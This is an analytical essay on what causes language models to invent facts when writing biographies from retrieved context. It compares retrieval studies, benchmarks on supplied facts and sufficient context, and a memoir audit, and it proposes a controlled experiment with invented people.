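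The scores in the central study agree with the predictions about coverage, extra documents and marked gaps. When text-unicorn-001 wrote about researchers, the unsupported rate fell from 92% for texts written from memory to 13% after one search and 5% with version A of planned retrieval. The texts were of similar length, so the rate fell because they had fewer invented sentences, not because supported sentences were added to the same number of invented ones. If supported and unsupported sentences are equally long, the unsupported part shrank from about 91 words to 10 and then to 5.

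Doubling the number of results from a single search lowered the larger model's scores on every list, while searches planned from an outline raised them. Marking the unanswered questions also led to fewer unsupported sentences than deleting them. This is a weaker test, because the marker is an instruction to skip the question. A model that follows it would write less about a missing fact, whatever usually causes it to invent facts.

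### Other explanations for the same scores

Only the search prompts restrict the model to the given text, so the drop from 92% to 13% could come from the snippets, the instruction or both. Godbole and colleagues conclude that support depends heavily on what the search retrieves and less on how the prompt is worded. Version A uses the same prompt as the single search, so the further drop to 5% can't come from the instruction. But Godbole and colleagues report no test in which the model has search results without the restriction, or writes from memory with an instruction to state only what it knows, so their results don't show how much of the much larger first drop comes from the snippets and how much from the instruction.

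Another possibility is that the model copies sentences from its snippets, which would give it a high score even if the snippets lack the facts a biography needs. For example, if a search for the invented biologist Clara Venn returned only her institute's parking rules, a paragraph copied from those rules would get full marks.

Copying doesn't seem to explain everything. With doubled search results, the share of text-unicorn-001's word pairs that appeared in the sources rose on three of the four lists, but the supported share fell on all four. In the test without an outline, 85% of word pairs matched the sources, compared with 83% after a single search, but the supported share was 4 points lower. This evidence is limited because a larger set of sources will match more word pairs by chance.

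Planned retrieval also gives the checker more text to search for support, although version B kept most of its lead in the enlarged-evidence test.

Finally, Godbole and colleagues never counted how many of the needed facts were in the context. They inferred better coverage from the extra searches and the better scores, which is partly circular because coverage is supposed to explain the scores.

The main comparisons avoid different objections:

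| Comparison | Same instruction | Same evidence for the checker | Needed facts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and single search | No | Yes | No |
| Single search and doubled results | Yes | No | No |
| Single search and version A | Yes | No | No |
| Single search and version B, enlarged evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Version B, gaps marked and gaps deleted | Except for the markers | Yes | No |

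An easy improvement would be to check the texts from version A and the single search against the same enlarged evidence. This would hold the instruction and the evidence constant and require no new texts.

### Supplying every permitted fact

Testing the prediction that models invent almost nothing when their context is complete requires a different kind of experiment. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and a list of short factual statements, and told them to add nothing else. The model had to include every statement in six of the tasks and could choose the ones it needed in the other two. A program split each text into claims, and GPT-4o mini checked them against the list.

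The paper's best-known result is that leading models hallucinate in more than 70% of their outputs. That figure overstates how often they add information, because it comes from the six tasks that require the output to include every statement, and it counts omissions as failures too. A biography that left out one of 50 facts would fail even if it invented nothing.

The two tasks with a free choice of statements count only additions:

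| Model | Average share of claims on the list (%) | Texts with nothing added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 65.2 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 36.7 |

GPT-4o added something to about a third of its texts, although it was given every fact it was allowed to use and clearly told to use no others. Of its news summaries of 20 to 25 words, 84% had no additions, compared with 51% of its answers based on long documents.

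The biography tasks required every statement, so their published scores combine additions with omissions. For the 183 people in the *FActScore* set, with about 50 statements each, GPT-4o's average F1 was 91.9%. This is enough to set a limit on the additions. If F is a text's F1, its precision is lowest when it omits nothing, so

precision ≥ F / (2 − F)

With F at 0.919, average precision must be at least 85%, so at most 15% of the claims in an average biography were additions.

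An addition isn't necessarily false. One of the 183 people is Donald Featherstone, who designed the plastic pink flamingo. If a model added that people put these flamingos on their lawns, the claim could be true and still fail the check. GPT-4o mini may also have rejected some claims that the list supported, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, an addition rate of about 10% is hard to describe as almost none. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may add less.

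The experiments also show how much the output depends on the model when the context stays the same. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep to the supplied statements. They removed random statements from a list, had a model write from the shorter list, and then trained Llama to prefer whichever of two texts matched the list it was given. On news summaries, the share of Llama's claims that were on the list rose from 77% to 97%.

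In another test, a larger Llama model drafted answers to requests such as naming politicians born in a given city, checked its own claims and kept the ones it accepted. Different small models then wrote the final answers from those claims. A web search supported between 53% and 86% of what each model wrote, compared with 19% for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B without supplied claims. Better context helped every model, but some still wrote much less accurate text from it than others.

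A program could avoid all additions by simply joining the supplied statements. He and colleagues tried this, and a grading model gave the results 2.0 out of 5 for following the request, compared with 3.75 for the untrained Llama. Writing a biography normally involves choosing, combining and rephrasing facts, and each step can introduce information that wasn't supplied.

What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of the facts it is given. In one task, the researchers attached facts about one famous person to another's name, so that James Clerk Maxwell became the author of *War and Peace*. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94% with the correct names to 75%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 84% to 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near zero because it usually declined to write the text. The context was as complete as before, so missing facts can't explain these drops. But few real biographies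 require a model to contradict such well-known facts.

### Answering without enough context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring what the central study inferred. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if the context contains enough information to give a plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a labeller can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

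The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given written instructions and one worked example, matched their labels on 93% of the pairs. AutoAIS, the checker from the central study, matched on 83%, even though it was given the correct answer to each question. When AutoAIS labelled a context sufficient, it was usually right, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts.

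Five models then answered the hand-labelled questions. The table gives the shares of wrong answers and abstentions in per cent:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
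| Gemma 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

When the context was insufficient, every model's share of correct answers fell sharply, from between 71% and 86% to between 8% and 23%. But only some models invented many more answers as a result. Claude's error rate rose by 33 points, while GPT-4o's rose by less than 3, which is one or two questions in a sample this small. GPT-4o mostly abstained instead.

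Adding documents can also make a model abstain less often. When Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro retrieved documents, its abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, and Claude's fell from 84% to 52%. Many of the new answers were correct, but others were wrong answers to questions the models would otherwise have declined. One search on a little-known person might have a similar effect, returning enough to make the model write confidently but too little to fill the biography. This probably didn't happen much with the PaLM 2 models, which already wrote full paragraphs about people they had almost no information on.

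Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to abstain by training it on 2,000 questions, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On a set of questions that require several facts, the trained model abstained 2% of the time, down from 12% before training, and gave more wrong answers.

A separate program did better by using both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide whether to release an answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those released by up to 10 percentage points. Version B similarly uses a confidence threshold to decide whether the search has answered each planned question.

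However, a model that skips every such question when writing a biography will omit some facts it could have recalled correctly. On larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by lucky guesses.

The questions were short, and each had one expected answer. A biographer can more easily leave out a detail without anyone noticing, so the error rates may not apply to biographies.

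### An autobiography with few records

A recent study seems to count strongly against the hypothesis. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 first-person daily entries about her own life. OpenAI models drafted it in 2025 from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, without her memoirs or other records. A language model later looked for evidence of the main scene in each entry. It found evidence for only 12 days, and the records contradicted the entry on 19 days. Many of the other entries put unsupported details into real settings. In one, she works 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. She did work there, but the figure appears nowhere in her records.

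Renze then had newer models write 60 of the entries again. With the original kind of input, every entry by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed the check. When GPT-5.4 also received material from Renze's records, 50 of its 60 entries (83.3%) still failed. Missing context is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the model invented scenes.

But GPT-5.4 had only a tiny part of that record. A program took up to six keywords from the day's quotation, searched her memoirs and other writing for lines that contained them, and supplied the six best extracts, each three lines long. For a quotation about patience, it would look for lines containing the word "patience", whether or not they described an event. The model therefore had 18 lines to work from, but the template still called for a personal story. The hypothesis predicts that a model will invent material in this situation.

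The 83.3% also doesn't measure how many scenes were invented. The raters were language models, and they saw only extracts that the same keyword method had found for the finished entry. A true scene could fail because the search missed the relevant page, or because Renze had never written about it. The raters also had to fail any entry that made no checkable statement, so an entry would have failed if GPT-5.4 had followed its instructions and admitted that it had no suitable memory. The raters found no contradictions in any of the 60 entries.

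The fall from 100% to 83.3% fits the prediction that more coverage means fewer unsupported statements, but it has the same weakness as the central study. GPT-5.4 received the extracts with an instruction to use only corroborated material, so the context and the instruction changed at once. The study also covers only one person, its author.

### Complete context and complete text

A model can have every fact it needs in its context and still write a thin biography, and it can avoid inventing facts by leaving things out. Even the agents that searched repeatedly for information about politicians omitted far more facts than they got wrong.

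Not every omission matters equally. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose a form of recall that gives more weight to important facts. For each request, their system retrieves documents, extracts short facts and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it answers the request, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the subject. The importance of a fact is

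importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the weight of each rating. Another judgement determines whether the text states or clearly implies the fact. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the text includes, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for Clara Venn has three facts, and α and β are both set to 1. Her profession, marine biologist, gets the top ratings and has an importance of 2. The name of her institute is rated 4 and 5, so its importance is 1.75, and her office number is rated 2 and 1, so its importance is 0.25. A biography that gives her profession and institute has a weighted recall of 94%, while one that gives her profession and office number has a weighted recall of 56%, even though both include two of the three facts.

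Jafari and colleagues asked six models to write biographies from memory for the 183 people in the *FActScore* set. With all facts weighted equally, precision was higher than recall for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best scores, with 14.1% precision and 10.9% recall, and Llama 3.1 70B was close on recall at 9.9%. The researchers then used the importance scores to select the top fact, the top five or the whole list, and found that models were fairly good at including a few very important facts but worse at covering everything relevant.

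The low precision probably reflects gaps in the evidence more than errors by the models. The system extracted only about 11 facts per person, while He and colleagues had about 50 for the same people, so many true claims may have had no support. On a broader set of factual requests, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

A ranked list of facts would also supply the measurement that the central study lacks. A judge could mark which facts appear in the search results before the model writes, and which appear in the finished text. The share in the search results would measure context completeness, and the share in the text would show how much of that information reached the reader. Versions A and B have the same search results, so their context completeness should be nearly equal. The test could then show whether version B's longer texts contain more of the important facts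 or just more facts.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the hypothesis properly, an experimenter would have to vary the number of needed facts in the context and keep everything else the same. Using invented people would make this easier, because a model can't have memorised anything about them. The experimenter could write 40 facts about each of 100 invented people, rank each person's facts by importance, and give the model 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. Adding irrelevant material, such as details about the person's home town, would keep the context the same length.

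The model would receive each list twice, once with an instruction to use only the supplied facts and once without it. The facts would be entries in a table, so the model would have no finished sentences to copy. The same checker would compare every text with all 40 facts and the irrelevant material. Any other specific claim about the person would be an invention, because no unrecorded facts about them would exist. The main results would be the number of inventions per text and weighted recall, since the share of claims that are invented can fall just because a text gets longer.

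If missing context is the main cause, the model should invent steadily less as it receives more of the facts it needs, with or without the instruction. If the instruction produced most of the improvement in the central study, it should sharply reduce inventions however many facts the model has, and adding facts should make little difference. Any inventions that remain when the model has all 40 facts would have to come from how it selects, combines and rephrases them.

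A second set of texts about real people would show how much memory contributes. The experimenter could remove facts at random, as He and colleagues did to create training data, and count how often the missing facts reappear in the biographies. If a birthplace was removed from the context but the biography still gives it correctly, the model must have remembered or guessed it.

The part with invented people would require 1,000 texts per model. He and colleagues spent less than $7 checking about 1,200 texts with GPT-4o mini, so cost is a small obstacle, though a stronger checker would be worth paying for. With 100 people, the 95% interval for a strict score would be at most about ±10 points.
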